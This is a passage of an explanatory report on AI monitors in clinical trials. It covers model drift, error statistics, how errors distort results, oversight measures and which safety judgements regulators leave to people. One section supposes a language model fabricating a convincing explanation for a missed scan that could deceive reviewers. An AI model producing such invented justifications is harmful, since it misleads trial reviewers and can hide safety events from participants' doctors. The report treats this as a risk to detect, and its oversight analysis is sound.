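Providers' updates to a model, like those that changed GPT-4's results in the Chinese heart trial, are easy to overlook. A sponsor should use a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it and find out when the provider will retire that version.

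The simplest retest is to run the old and new versions on the same labelled records and look at where they differ. Suppose the old version finds 88 of 100 true cases and the new one finds 79, with 12 cases found only by the old version and three only by the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 4% of the time, which is good evidence that the new version is worse. A sponsor that treated these as results from two separate samples could miss this, because the difference between 88 and 79 could then plausibly be chance.

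Language models can give different answers to the same record on different days, even without an update. FDA suggests repeatability studies to measure this variation. If a model flags a participant's missed scan in only three runs out of five, the sponsor should know that before comparing the model with another version.

A protocol amendment can make old labels wrong. Suppose the sponsor widens the permitted window for scans from seven days to ten. A scan nine days late was a deviation before the amendment but isn't one afterwards. If the sponsor retests with the old labels, the results will favour a classifier that ignores the new rule over one that follows it. Experts have to relabel the affected records before the retest.

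FDA's device centre is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). The proposed checks include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. This approach could suit a device that hospitals use for years, but it is less suitable for a single trial, which may end before the AI monitor has processed 59 true cases. A sponsor that uses the same AI monitor in many trials could combine the results if the trials are similar enough and the model hasn't changed.

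## How do AI monitors fail, and what does that do to a trial?

An AI monitor can miss a real problem or flag a record with nothing wrong. A missed event can leave a participant without help and make a harmful drug look safer than it is. A false flag wastes staff time, and if nobody removes it before the analysis, it can distort the results more than a miss does.

Tests on past records have revealed several causes of these errors. Nobody seems to have published a report of an error by an AI monitor in a live trial, but that is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

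### Faults in the records

An AI monitor can't find what nobody said or wrote down, such as the angiographies that never came up in the Chinese heart trial's follow-up calls. Medical records hold more detail than a short phone call, but they contain mistakes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) cites a survey of over 22,000 patients in which 21% reported an error in their notes, and 42% of those patients thought the error was serious. It also cites an analysis of outpatient notes in which 70% of the text came from templates or earlier notes. If a doctor copies "admitted with pneumonia" from January's note into February's and March's, a monitor may count one admission as three. A new symptom is also easy to overlook in a page of old text. These figures come from ordinary care, but trials often rely on the same records.

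Vague descriptions also cause errors, including about a quarter of the errors that GPT-5.2 found in Merck's sorting of deviations. Spyroglou and colleagues attribute roughly another 15% to rare types of deviation. They don't report how many rare deviations the sample contained, so the error rate for those is unknown but probably above the overall 11%.

Translation can make a vague note worse. Merck's system reads only English, and Spyroglou and colleagues acknowledge that translated descriptions may lose information. For example, a German nurse might write "Patient nicht nüchtern" to report that a patient had not fasted before a blood test. "Nüchtern" can also mean sober, so if the note is translated as "patient not sober", the classifier may file a broken fasting rule as an alcohol problem.

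### Changes during the trial

A monitor that works well at the start of a trial may perform worse later because of drift, a change in a model's performance caused by changes in its inputs or setting.

Nobody seems to have measured how a protocol amendment affects an AI monitor, but suppose Ruth's sponsor amends the protocol to let hospitals use MRI instead of CT. A classifier trained on notes about CT scans may not recognise "MRI cancelled, no slot until April" as a missed tumour assessment. A language model would probably interpret the note correctly, but if its prompt still contains the old rule, it may flag every MRI as a deviation. Correcting the prompt might be enough to fix the language model, while the classifier would need new labelled examples.

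A provider can also change the model itself. When Shi and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-4, its specificity, recall and agreement with the experts all changed.

| Date | Agreement with experts | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96% | 91% |
| January 2024 | 83% | 95% | 81% |
| April 2025 | 87% | 92% | 97.5% |

The share of true "yes" answers that GPT-4 missed doubled between the first and last dates, from about 4% to 8%. Anyone who tracked only agreement would have missed this change, because agreement was almost the same on both dates.

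### Prompts and explanations

At Roche, recall ranged from 34% to 85% depending on the prompt. The prompt mattered much less in the Chinese heart trial, where GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 87.6% of answers with plain instructions, 86.8% with a worked example, and 86.0% when told to reason step by step. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Roche's prompts described a fuzzy category in different ways, whereas Shi and colleagues asked direct questions, such as whether the participant had died.

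Language models can also invent facts. Shi and colleagues list this among the causes of their model's errors but don't count how many it caused. CIOMS warns that invented output can be coherent and convincing enough to deceive the people checking it.

Suppose a model fails to flag Ruth's missed scan and invents an explanation: "The scan took place on 9 March, within the permitted window." A reviewer might accept this because it contains a date and applies the right rule. Even an explanation with no false statements can mislead, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

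A sponsor could require the model to quote the sentence it relied on, and have ordinary software check that the sentence is in the record. This would catch the invented scan, but it wouldn't catch a conclusion that the quoted sentence doesn't support.

### Has an AI monitor failed in a live trial?

There seems to be no public account of an AI monitor that missed a serious event or raised a damaging false alarm in a live trial. The closest case is Bayezian's false alarm about the day-14 laboratory test, and it is unclear whether a hospital ever had to deal with that alarm.

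Regulators have acted on excessive reliance on AI outside clinical trials. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that errors are rare, because sponsors don't normally publish their errors. Trial data are confidential, which is why Merck describes no individual cases, good or bad. A company that discovered a missed event would probably correct it without telling the public. The company may also not know about the error, because a reviewer who reads a false flag can recognise it, but a missed event stays hidden until someone finds it another way.

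### How errors change the results

Suppose a sponsor uses an AI monitor to count the participants who develop serious lung inflammation. The true rates are 10% in the tablet group and 5% in the placebo group, so the tablet doubles the risk. If the monitor has 80% recall in both groups and raises no false flags, it will count 8% and 4%. The risk still appears doubled, but the sponsor would report four extra cases per 100 people instead of five.

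Now suppose the monitor has a specificity of 95%, so it also counts 5% of the people who didn't have lung inflammation. In the tablet group, this adds 4.5 false cases per 100 participants to the eight true ones, for an observed rate of 12.5%. In the placebo group, it adds 4.75 to the four true ones, for a rate of 8.75%. The ratio falls to about 1.4, because nearly equal numbers of false cases have diluted the true ones. The general formula is:

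Observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) applies this formula to studies that match people's records across databases, and finds that specificity matters more than recall, especially when events are rare. If the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, even a recall of 99% and a specificity of 99.9% reduce the measured ratio between them from 2 to 1.83.

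The effect is smaller for common outcomes. A hypothetical trial in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* has response rates of 80% and 40%. A classifier with 80% recall and 95% specificity would lower the measured ratio of these rates only from 2 to 1.86.

Errors also make a real effect harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk of lung inflammation, the trial would need about 430 people per group if the counts were perfect. It would need about 550 with 80% recall, and about 1,060 with 80% recall and 95% specificity.

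A team in Seattle faced this problem in a trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The outcome was whether doctors had documented a conversation about the goals of a patient's care. This is not a safety outcome, but the same statistics apply. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, calculated that the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points if people read all the notes. If a language classifier measured the outcome alone, the smallest detectable difference would be 7.6 points, and the trial would have needed nearly twice as many patients to detect a difference of 5.4.

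Reading everything would have taken about 3,000 hours and cost $195,000. The team instead had people read only the 0.8% of passages that the classifier scored above a set threshold. The estimated recall was 93%. Because people removed the false flags, the smallest detectable difference would have been about 5.7 points, slightly larger than with a full reading.

The formula uses specificity per participant, which can be much lower than specificity per record because a participant with many records gives the classifier many chances to raise a false flag. At a recall of about 90%, the classifier that Lee and colleagues tested had a specificity of 88% for single notes but only 70% for patients.

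Imperfect recall doesn't always change a trial's conclusion. In DELIVER, a heart failure trial, researchers tested an AI system on 1,597 possible events, according to Aggarwal and Bhatt. The system's recall was 88%, but the estimated treatment effect was nearly the same as with the usual expert committee. The hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in the trial's two groups, were 0.76 and 0.77. One likely reason is that the system judged only events that someone had already flagged, so it couldn't add false events among the other participants.

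A sponsor who knows the monitor's recall and specificity can reverse the calculation:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the tablet group, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, which is the correct 10%. In a study of 85,203 Australian prisoners, Moore and colleagues used an equivalent formula, which raised the number of deaths from 5,137 to 5,540. But the correction depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the sponsor wrongly believed that the specificity was 90%, the corrected rate in the placebo group would be about −2%. Moore and colleagues recommend presenting the uncorrected results as the main findings.

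### When recall differs between the groups

The calculations above assume that the monitor works equally well in both groups. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* advises researchers to justify this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the ratio can move in either direction, even without any false flags.

| True rates (tablet, placebo) | Recall (tablet, placebo) | Observed rates (tablet, placebo) | Observed ratio |
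|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 8%, 4% | 2.0 |
| 10%, 5% | 60%, 90% | 6%, 4.5% | 1.3 |
| 10%, 5% | 90%, 60% | 9%, 3% | 3.0 |
| 5%, 5% | 90%, 60% | 4.5%, 3% | 1.5 |

In the last row, the tablet doesn't cause lung inflammation at all, but it appears to raise the risk by half.

This can happen in a blinded trial because the treatment can affect what goes into the records. Suppose Ruth's tablet often causes a rash. Participants who get one see a doctor more, so they have more notes. If the monitor has a 60% chance of finding lung inflammation in one note, it has an 84% chance of finding it in at least one of two (assuming the chances are independent). Recall would then be higher in the tablet group.

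Staff may also guess that participants with a rash are taking the tablet and question them more closely about other symptoms. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* similarly notes that knowing a patient's symptoms may influence an assessor at the hospital.

Recall could also be lower in the tablet group. If lung inflammation caused by the tablet starts with a mild cough, while most other cases start with a fever, a classifier trained mainly on the other cases will miss more of the tablet cases.

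Nobody seems to have measured such a difference in a blinded drug trial. In the Chinese heart trial, the model's recall was 97% in one group and 98% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. But that trial didn't test a drug, so there were no side effects to change the records.

### What false flags cost

If a reviewer can't dismiss a false flag using the trial database, the sponsor may send the hospital a query, a formal question that the coordinator has to answer. There seem to be no published figures on how much time hospitals spend on queries from AI monitors, so the following numbers are hypothetical.

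Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 notes from Ruth's trial, and 5% of them describe important deviations. With a specificity of 95%, it raises 475 false flags. If 40% of these lead to queries that take 20 minutes each, the 40 hospitals together spend about 63 hours answering 190 queries. With a specificity of 56%, as in Roche's test, they would spend about 560 hours on almost 1,700 queries, or about 42 per hospital.

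Too many queries might also make the records worse. A coordinator who learns that "unwell, CT rebooked" always leads to a query may start writing only "CT rebooked".

Wrongly flagging a whole hospital can be more expensive because it may lead to an audit. At Merck, about 580 of the site flags could be due to chance, even if the method's assumptions hold.

Sponsors can reduce the burden by sending queries only about the most important risks. Applied Clinical Trials' *ACT Brief* (2026) reports an analysis of 2,000 trials in which only 16% of the identified safety risks were rated high.

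False flags could also lead a sponsor to pause a trial unnecessarily. In the earlier example of a 20-person trial, a harmless drug had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm at four cases. That chance would rise to 9% if the sponsor counted unchecked flags from a monitor with 80% recall and 95% specificity. During a pause, new patients can't join, and participants may miss doses of a drug that is helping them. A doctor could read four records in an hour or two, so a sponsor would rarely have a good reason to pause a trial before someone checked the flags.

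Following up a flag can also reveal which treatment a participant is taking. Before reporting a suspected unexpected serious reaction to regulators, a sponsor normally looks up the participant's treatment. If a false flag leads to this step, the treatment is revealed unnecessarily. Sponsors usually restrict the information to a few safety staff, but if it reaches the investigator, it may affect how they judge the participant's later symptoms.

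The pattern of flags could also unblind staff. If the tablet lowers white blood cell counts and the monitor flags every low count, a coordinator may guess who is taking it. Aggarwal and Bhatt say researchers need to evaluate whether AI with access to large amounts of data can unblind a trial. Nobody seems to have documented a case of this happening.

### Monitoring the monitor

People can find out directly what an AI monitor misses only by reading unflagged records, which takes too long to do every day. Between those reviews, a sponsor can track measures that don't need new labels. The table lists measures suggested by CIOMS and in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025), and adds the share of records flagged.

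| Measure | What it can detect | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Length and wording of incoming notes | New forms, new sites or an amended protocol | Whether the model handles them correctly |
| Share of records flagged | A change in the trial or the model | Which of the two has changed |
| Response time and cost per record | A model update that the provider didn't announce | Whether the new version is better |
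| How often reviewers accept flags | A possible rise in false flags | Missed events |
| Answers to a fixed set of labelled records | The effect of a model update | Problems with new kinds of records |
| Grades from a second model | Possible errors in a large number of records | Errors that both models make |

If the share of records the monitor flags falls from 9% to 5%, for example, the hospitals may be having fewer deviations or the monitor may be missing more of them. The sponsor needs newly labelled records to find out which.

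Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor language models differently from older classifiers. An older classifier usually does one task and tends to get worse as patients become less like those in its training data. A language model can do dozens of tasks and wasn't trained for any particular group of patients, so its performance won't necessarily decline, although its behaviour can still vary unpredictably. They propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they require, such as summarising, extracting information or translating, and pools the errors within each group.

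In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to write three kinds of summary. Summaries of each kind occasionally omit important information, but too rarely for staff to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors from all three, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it fixes them by shortening the input.

A sponsor could do the same across its trials. Suppose a model performs four extraction tasks, and staff check 100 outputs from each every month. They normally find two errors per task, but this month they find five in each. Five or more errors in a single task would occur by chance about one month in 20, so each result looks unremarkable on its own. But the total is 20 errors instead of the expected eight, and a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months.

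Pooling can also hide a problem. Suppose monthly errors rise from two to eight in the task that extracts adverse events and stay at two in each of the other three tasks. Eight or more errors in one task would occur by chance in about one month in 900, which is a clear warning. A pooled total of 14 or more would occur by chance in about one month in 30, which is a much weaker warning. The sponsor should therefore look at both the separate and the pooled results. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses need their own monitoring, and detecting serious adverse events is presumably one of them. Their article proposes the method but doesn't test it.

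They also recommend deciding in advance who will diagnose a decline and what will replace the model if it fails. CIOMS similarly wants AI used in critical safety processes to be covered by an organisation's business continuity plan. In Ruth's trial, the central monitor might go back to reading every note until the sponsor has fixed the fault. Somebody also has to recheck the records the faulty version processed. If recall fell in January and staff noticed in March, two months of unflagged notes could contain missed events.

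## Which judgements need a person?

After an AI monitor flags an event, somebody has to decide what the event means and what to do about it. Current rules assign most of these decisions to the investigator or the sponsor. But a sponsor is usually a company, and the rules mostly don't specify how much of its decision an employee has to make and how much a program can make.

The reason to involve a person can be legal (a rule makes a particular party responsible), epistemic (a person has or can get information that the monitor can't) or ethical (a person should answer for the choice even if software would produce an equally good decision). The entries in the last column of the table are judgements rather than rules.

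| Decision | Who decides | Main reason for a person | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a deviation important? | Sponsor, using criteria set for the trial | Epistemic | Sort routine cases, with sample checks |
| Is an event serious? | Investigator or sponsor, and one "yes" is enough | Legal, and epistemic in borderline cases | Mark events as serious, but not dismiss them |
| Was it expected? | Sponsor | Legal | Nearly all of the comparison |
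| Could the drug have caused it? | Investigator gives an opinion, sponsor decides | Legal and epistemic | Collect the evidence |
| Should someone break the blind? | Sponsor for a report, investigator for treatment | Ethical and epistemic | Prepare the request |
| Does it need an urgent report? | Sponsor | Legal | Draft the report and track the deadline |
| Should the trial pause or stop? | Sponsor, often on a committee's advice | Ethical | Supply the figures |

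### Importance, seriousness and expectedness

No rule requires a person to classify every deviation, so the case for using one depends on what that person can find out. Ruth's missed scan looks important in the deviation log, but the hospital that admitted her on 19 March took a CT scan of her chest, and the investigator may be able to use it if it shows her tumours clearly. A central monitor can ring the site and ask, which a classifier that reads only the log can't do. A classifier with access to the discharge letter might suggest that the CT scan could be used. People's classifications can't be assumed correct either, since Roche's two experts disagreed on a fifth of their records.

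Software could sort the routine deviations and pass the difficult ones to a person. Niklas Norén of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, describes this option in Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, for a program that codes medicine names. This option works only if the program can recognise difficult cases.

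The rule for judging seriousness is stricter. The US regulation, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, covers trials under an investigational new drug application (IND), which a sponsor normally needs to test an unapproved drug in the United States. Under it, an event is serious if it meets the criteria "in the view of either the investigator or sponsor". If Ruth's investigator calls her admission serious, neither an AI monitor nor the sponsor's doctor can overrule that.

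The regulation also includes events that don't meet the usual criteria but could, "based upon appropriate medical judgment", endanger the patient. One example is allergic narrowing of the airways that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room or at home. A program that looks only for hospital admissions would miss it. It therefore makes sense to let software mark events as serious, but to have a doctor check doubtful ones before anyone treats them as non-serious.

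Whether an adverse event was expected is easier to automate because it only requires comparing the event with a document. In the US this is usually the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug. If the brochure lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If it lists only strokes in general, inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected because it is more specific.

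The everyday meaning of "expected" could easily mislead a language model. The 2021 draft of *Sponsor Responsibilities*, FDA's guidance on safety reporting, distinguishes "expected" reactions from "anticipated" events. A heart attack in a trial of older people is anticipated, because some would have one without the drug. It is still unexpected unless the investigator's brochure lists it as a suspected effect of the drug. Even a side effect known from similar drugs stays unexpected until the brochure lists it for this one. A good prompt can explain these rules, and a person would then mainly need to check that the program has the current brochure.

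### Could the drug have caused it?

FDA calls this usually the most difficult decision in safety reporting. The investigator must give an opinion on every serious adverse event, but the sponsor decides whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. Under the US regulation, this means that there is evidence to suggest a causal relationship. The regulation gives three examples of such evidence:

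- a single case of something rare that drugs are well known to cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction
- one or more cases of something that drugs don't often cause but that is rare in the people taking this one, such as a torn tendon
- a comparison showing that a common event happens more often with the drug than without it

If the sponsor finds evidence that the drug caused an event, it must report the event even if the investigator rules the drug out. FDA doesn't want an expedited report when the investigator suspects the drug but the sponsor finds no evidence. An older ICH guideline, E2A, instead recommends expedited reporting if either one suspects the drug.

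Ruth's chemotherapy can also inflame the lungs, so FDA might treat her case as an anticipated event that means little by itself. The sponsor would then have to compare the number of cases in the two groups before reporting. Under E2A, her investigator's suspicion could be enough for a report.

The investigator can examine Ruth, ask whether her husband had the same cold, order a test for viruses, and see whether she recovers after stopping the tablet. The sponsor has results from animals, other trials and similar drugs. An AI monitor could have most of the sponsor's information and could probably search it more thoroughly than a busy doctor, but it can't get new evidence from the patient unless a person acts on its suggestion. For a single case, that is a better reason to involve a doctor than any special human talent for weighing the evidence.

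FDA says the decision about patterns across many participants is "almost never a simple application of a planned statistical analysis". Its draft lists factors such as whether higher doses cause more events, whether the timing fits, and whether other trials show the same increase. Software can help with all of these, and CIOMS includes causality assessment among its eight worked examples of AI in drug safety. But there is no formula for combining the factors, so two careful sponsors could reach different conclusions from the same data.

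### When does the reporting clock start?

A sponsor must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to FDA and all participating investigators within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies for reporting. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify FDA within seven calendar days of first receiving the information.

The 15-day rule is less clear in practice, because FDA's web page *IND Application Reporting* also counts those days from first receipt. The 2021 draft offers a way to reconcile the two. FDA expects sponsors to count from first receipt when a single case is enough to require a report, because they will know at once that they must report it. If they need several cases or a comparison between groups, they count from the day they decide that they must report.

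Suppose Ruth's investigator tells the sponsor about her admission on 23 March.

| Situation | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Her case alone clearly qualifies | 23 March | 7 April |
| The sponsor needs the two later cases as well, and decides on 2 April | 2 April | 17 April |
| The reaction put her at immediate risk of death, and the sponsor suspects the tablet | 23 March | 30 March |

FDA finalised the guidance in December 2025. The main changes concern comparisons between groups, small development programmes and electronic reports, according to the Federal Register notice (2025). In August 2026, FitzGerald, Garimella and Grant told trial staff in *FDA's Updated IND Safety Reporting Guidance* that the regulations and both deadlines were unchanged.

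No regulator seems to have said publicly whether an AI flag that nobody has reviewed can start either clock. The closest official answer comes from NCI, the US National Cancer Institute, which gives investigators in its own trials 24 hours to report a serious adverse event. If a relative phones an investigator to say that a participant is in hospital, as happened with Ruth's, NCI says the 24 hours begin once there is enough basic information to assess the event and the investigator has judged it serious. By analogy, an unreviewed flag wouldn't start the clock. But NCI is describing an investigator's deadline in its own trials, so the analogy may not hold for a sponsor's report to FDA.

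The regulation's wording suggests different answers for the two deadlines. A flag probably doesn't start a 15-day clock that depends on the sponsor's decision, because a flag is only a reason to look. A sponsor that let software decide which events to report without human review would find this harder to argue.

The seven-day deadline is more worrying. Suppose a hospital letter about a near-fatal reaction reaches the sponsor's system on a Friday evening. The AI monitor flags it within a minute, and a doctor reads the flag on Monday morning. FDA could argue that the sponsor received the information on Friday and has only four days left. On that reading, the seven days would have started on Friday even if the monitor had missed the letter.

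A sponsor could argue that an unread letter isn't yet information about a suspected reaction, because nobody has considered whether the drug was the cause. Otherwise a sponsor with a direct feed from hospital records would be responsible for every sentence in them from the moment it arrived. But the regulation also requires sponsors to review safety information promptly, so leaving a serious flag unread for days would be hard to defend.

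Until a regulator answers, the safest policy is to start the clock when the record arrives and have someone read the most serious flags every day. NCI already has staff check its safety mailbox at weekends and on holidays. A sponsor could also ask its FDA review division in advance. The regulation allows the division's director to agree to a different format or frequency for reports, but it doesn't explicitly allow a different starting point for the clock.

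### Breaking the blind

Sponsors normally look up a participant's treatment before sending an expedited report about a single case, as FDA recommends in the 2021 draft. If Ruth was taking the placebo, the tablet can't have caused the reaction and there is nothing to report. The investigator may also need this information to treat her.

A person should decide whether to look up which treatment a patient received, because a doctor who has learned the treatment can't forget it. FDA isn't worried about this happening occasionally, partly because it expects such cases to be rare. They would no longer be rare if an AI monitor looked up the treatment every time it raised a flag.

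Knowing the treatment in one case is also little help in judging common events. The draft describes two methods for such events. In the first, the sponsor estimates in advance how often an event should happen and counts cases in both groups together. Someone compares the groups only if the total is much higher than estimated. In the second, a separate team compares the groups regularly.

The first method protects the blind better but can miss real harm. Suppose Ruth's trial has 400 participants, half of them on the tablet, and the sponsor expects 20 participants (5%) to develop serious lung inflammation. If the tablet doubles the risk, the total will rise by only half, to about 30 cases, with 20 on the tablet and ten on the placebo. If the sponsor compares the groups only when the total reaches 30, it will miss the problem about half the time. A lower limit would catch it more often but also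 cause more unnecessary unblinding.

The final guidance includes revised methods that reduce the need for unblinding, according to the Federal Register notice. AI can help with the first method by counting cases more completely, but even a perfect count of the combined groups can't show which group each case came from.

### Why the data monitoring committee sees more

If the sponsor's staff knew that the tablet was doing well, they might recruit different patients, judge ambiguous scans more generously, or change the analysis to suit the results, even without intending to cheat. But somebody has to compare the groups, because otherwise a harmful drug could go unnoticed until the trial ends. A data monitoring committee can do it because its members don't run the trial.

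The committee can also weigh harms against benefits. A comparison of side effects alone might show that the tablet causes more lung inflammation, but the committee can see that it also extends lives. In the draft, FDA suggests that the committee could help decide which safety findings need an expedited report, but acknowledges that this would be a new role for most committees. A sponsor that prefers another team has to keep that team separate from everyone who conducts or analyses the trial.

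Trial staff shouldn't see effectiveness results even under labels such as "group A" and "group B", because anyone who works out which group is which would know the results. A separate safety team should see only the unblinded data it needs to assess the event.

FDA wrote these safeguards with people in mind. Suppose a sponsor uses one AI monitor to screen notes nightly for its own staff and to prepare quarterly comparisons for the committee. If both jobs use the same stored data, a summary for the central monitor might mention which treatment a participant received. Access controls could prevent such an obvious leak.

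A leak through the scores would be harder to notice. If developers adjust the AI monitor using the committee's data, it may learn that a cough is more likely to mean lung inflammation in someone taking the tablet. If it learns this and has access to treatment codes, it will give higher scores to coughs in the tablet group. A central monitor who sees two similar notes with very different scores could then guess which patient is taking the tablet, even though no treatment code appears on the screen.

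The simplest precaution is to run two copies that share no memory, logs or adjustments. The committee's copy should send nothing to the sponsor, and the committee's members should pass on only their recommendation. The people who maintain the committee's copy also need to be separate from the trial team.

### Pausing or stopping the trial

The data monitoring committee recommends whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor normally decides. The FDA can also order a halt, and an ethics committee can withdraw its approval. An investigator can take a single participant off the drug without approval from any of them.

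Many trials set statistical limits in advance, and software can report when the results cross one. The committee then has to decide what to do. Suppose the tablet adds three months of life on average but causes severe lung inflammation in one participant in 20. Stopping would protect future participants from the inflammation but deprive them of the extra months. It could also leave doctors unsure whether the tablet works. A model could estimate each of these consequences, perhaps better than the committee. But the decision also depends on how much risk it is right to ask volunteers to take, and the volunteers are entitled to have someone explain and defend that decision. This reason for keeping a person would remain even if the model's predictions were perfect.

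### How reliable are people without AI?

An AI monitor should be compared with what people actually achieve. Norén makes this point about drug safety in general, and wants to know how often people make mistakes when they are hungry, bored or distracted at work, not just in a controlled experiment.

*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) tested the traditional method of checking trial data against hospital records. The trial compared two treatments in 533 people with pancreatic cancer, and monitors had checked all of the data. The paper compared the trial's results using the data before and after checking.

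The checks found errors in most types of data but hardly affected the main result. The hazard ratio for death was 1.18 with or without them, and the results for the time until the cancer grew or the patient died were also similar. But without the checks, the difference in tumour response between the treatments would have looked considerably larger than it was. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a tumour shrinking on the two treatments, was 2.45 without the checks and 1.67 with them, mostly because of differences in the CT scans.

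This is good evidence against checking every number by hand, but it comes from one trial. Deaths are easy to record, and the errors seem to have been random, whereas a hospital that hides harm would cause systematic errors. The result for tumour response suggests that human checks are most useful where the data depend on interpretation, which is also where an AI monitor is most likely to need help.

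*Triggered or Routine Site Monitoring Visits for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of TEMPER, a study that tested whether trial teams can tell from central data which hospitals to visit. In three cancer trials, the researchers paired 42 hospitals that had set off warning triggers with 42 similar hospitals that had not. Monitors visited both hospitals in each pair within four weeks.

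| Hospitals with at least one new major or critical problem | Triggered | Not triggered | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 37 of 42 (88%) | 34 of 42 (81%) | 7 points (−8 to 23) |
| Without problems of renewed consent | 36 of 42 (86%) | 25 of 42 (60%) | 26 points (8 to 44) |

In the main analysis, the triggers barely distinguished between the hospitals. They did better when the team left out problems with renewed consent, which participants give when the information about a trial changes. Even then, most hospitals that the triggers had passed as normal had a serious problem that nobody had spotted centrally.

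In TEMPER, the triggers that people had designed were poor at choosing which hospitals to visit, so an AI monitor might well choose better. But monitors who visited the hospitals found problems that weren't apparent in the central data, often in consent paperwork, and a program can't detect a missing signature on a form it doesn't receive. Stenning and colleagues saw no sign that the problems threatened safety across a trial or its results, so the high percentages are less alarming than they sound.

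Evidence on causality judgements comes from suspected drug reactions in general, not from trial monitoring. When Naranjo and colleagues developed their checklist in 1981, they had two doctors and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions. Pairs of judges agreed on 38–63% of cases without the checklist and 83–92% with it. In *Agreement of Expert Judgment in Causality Assessment of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Arimone, Bégaud and colleagues (2005) had five senior experts assess 150 drug–event pairs without a checklist. The experts' agreement was not far above chance, with a kappa of 0.20.

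The checklist made people more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Doctors could all give Ruth the same score and still be wrong about the tablet. An AI monitor could also be consistent but wrong. There is often no way to find out who was right about a single case, so a high rate of agreement with doctors wouldn't prove much about the monitor's accuracy.

### How much should sponsors automate?

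The strongest argument for automating more is that people are inconsistent, particularly about causality. If two doctors would give different answers, whether a sponsor reports an event depends partly on which of them is on duty. A fixed version of a model would at least apply similar standards to every case. A sponsor could also test the model on thousands of past cases, which it can't do with a newly hired doctor.

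Workload is the other argument. FitzGerald and colleagues give the example of a well-known cancer drug being used in about 200 studies at 1,500 sites. One expedited report can lead to thousands of submissions and ethics reviews, and the same committee may receive the same report from many hospitals. The problem is real, although FitzGerald works for a company that sells ethics reviews. Software could remove the duplicates and check which committees have already received a report, and neither task needs medical judgement.

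PharmTech (2026) argues that fully automated processing could be nearly instantaneous and make current deadlines for suspected reactions obsolete. This seems plausible for the paperwork, but less so when the sponsor is waiting for a virus test, a scan or a third patient, because faster processing wouldn't make these arrive sooner.

One argument for keeping people is that they can go and get this missing context. Another is that models are hard to validate on rare events, but that doesn't show that a doctor would do better. Few trials will have enough cases of Stevens-Johnson syndrome to test whether a model recognises it. Most doctors have also seen few cases, though, and a model may have been trained on far more descriptions of it than they have read.

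Answerability is a stronger argument. If FDA disagrees with a sponsor about whether a pattern of events needed a report, it will look mainly at how and why the sponsor reached its decision. A doctor's account of a decision may be as incomplete as a language model's, but the doctor can answer questions, admit to overlooking something, and be responsible for doing it differently next time.

Sponsors could let software escalate any case but allow only a person to dismiss one. This works well for judging seriousness, where a mistaken "yes" takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, but badly for decisions where escalation itself does harm. An unnecessary look at the treatment code can't be undone, and a needless pause may interrupt someone's treatment. An expedited report with no real evidence behind it can go to 1,500 hospitals and distract staff from the reports that matter.

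## Does human review catch the monitor's errors?

People who review an AI monitor's flags can remove the false ones, but they never see the cases the monitor missed. They also leave some false flags in place. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice from software, even after a course on how to question it.

Nearly all of these experiments are about diagnosis. In the one detailed test with trial staff, AI help made reviewers faster and much more consistent, but not clearly better at grading how severe an event was.

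### What reviewing flags can fix

The table compares different kinds of review using the invented counts from Ruth's trial, where the classifier flags 90 of 1,000 records and finds 40 of the 50 important deviations.

| Review | True cases found | False flags left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 44% | 80% |
| Perfect review of the 90 flags | 40 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Review that dismisses 10% of true flags and accepts 20% of false ones | 36 | 10 | 78% | 72% |
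| Perfect review of all 1,000 records | 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who judges every flag correctly raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 80%. In practice, reviewers sometimes dismiss true flags, which lowers recall. Reviewing flags raises recall only when someone reading a flagged note happens to notice a problem the monitor missed in the same participant's file.

A sponsor could instead have staff read every record with the AI's suggested label beside it. Staff could then catch deviations the AI missed, but only if they keep checking when the label is "no deviation." They may stop because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence.

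### Doctors who receive wrong advice

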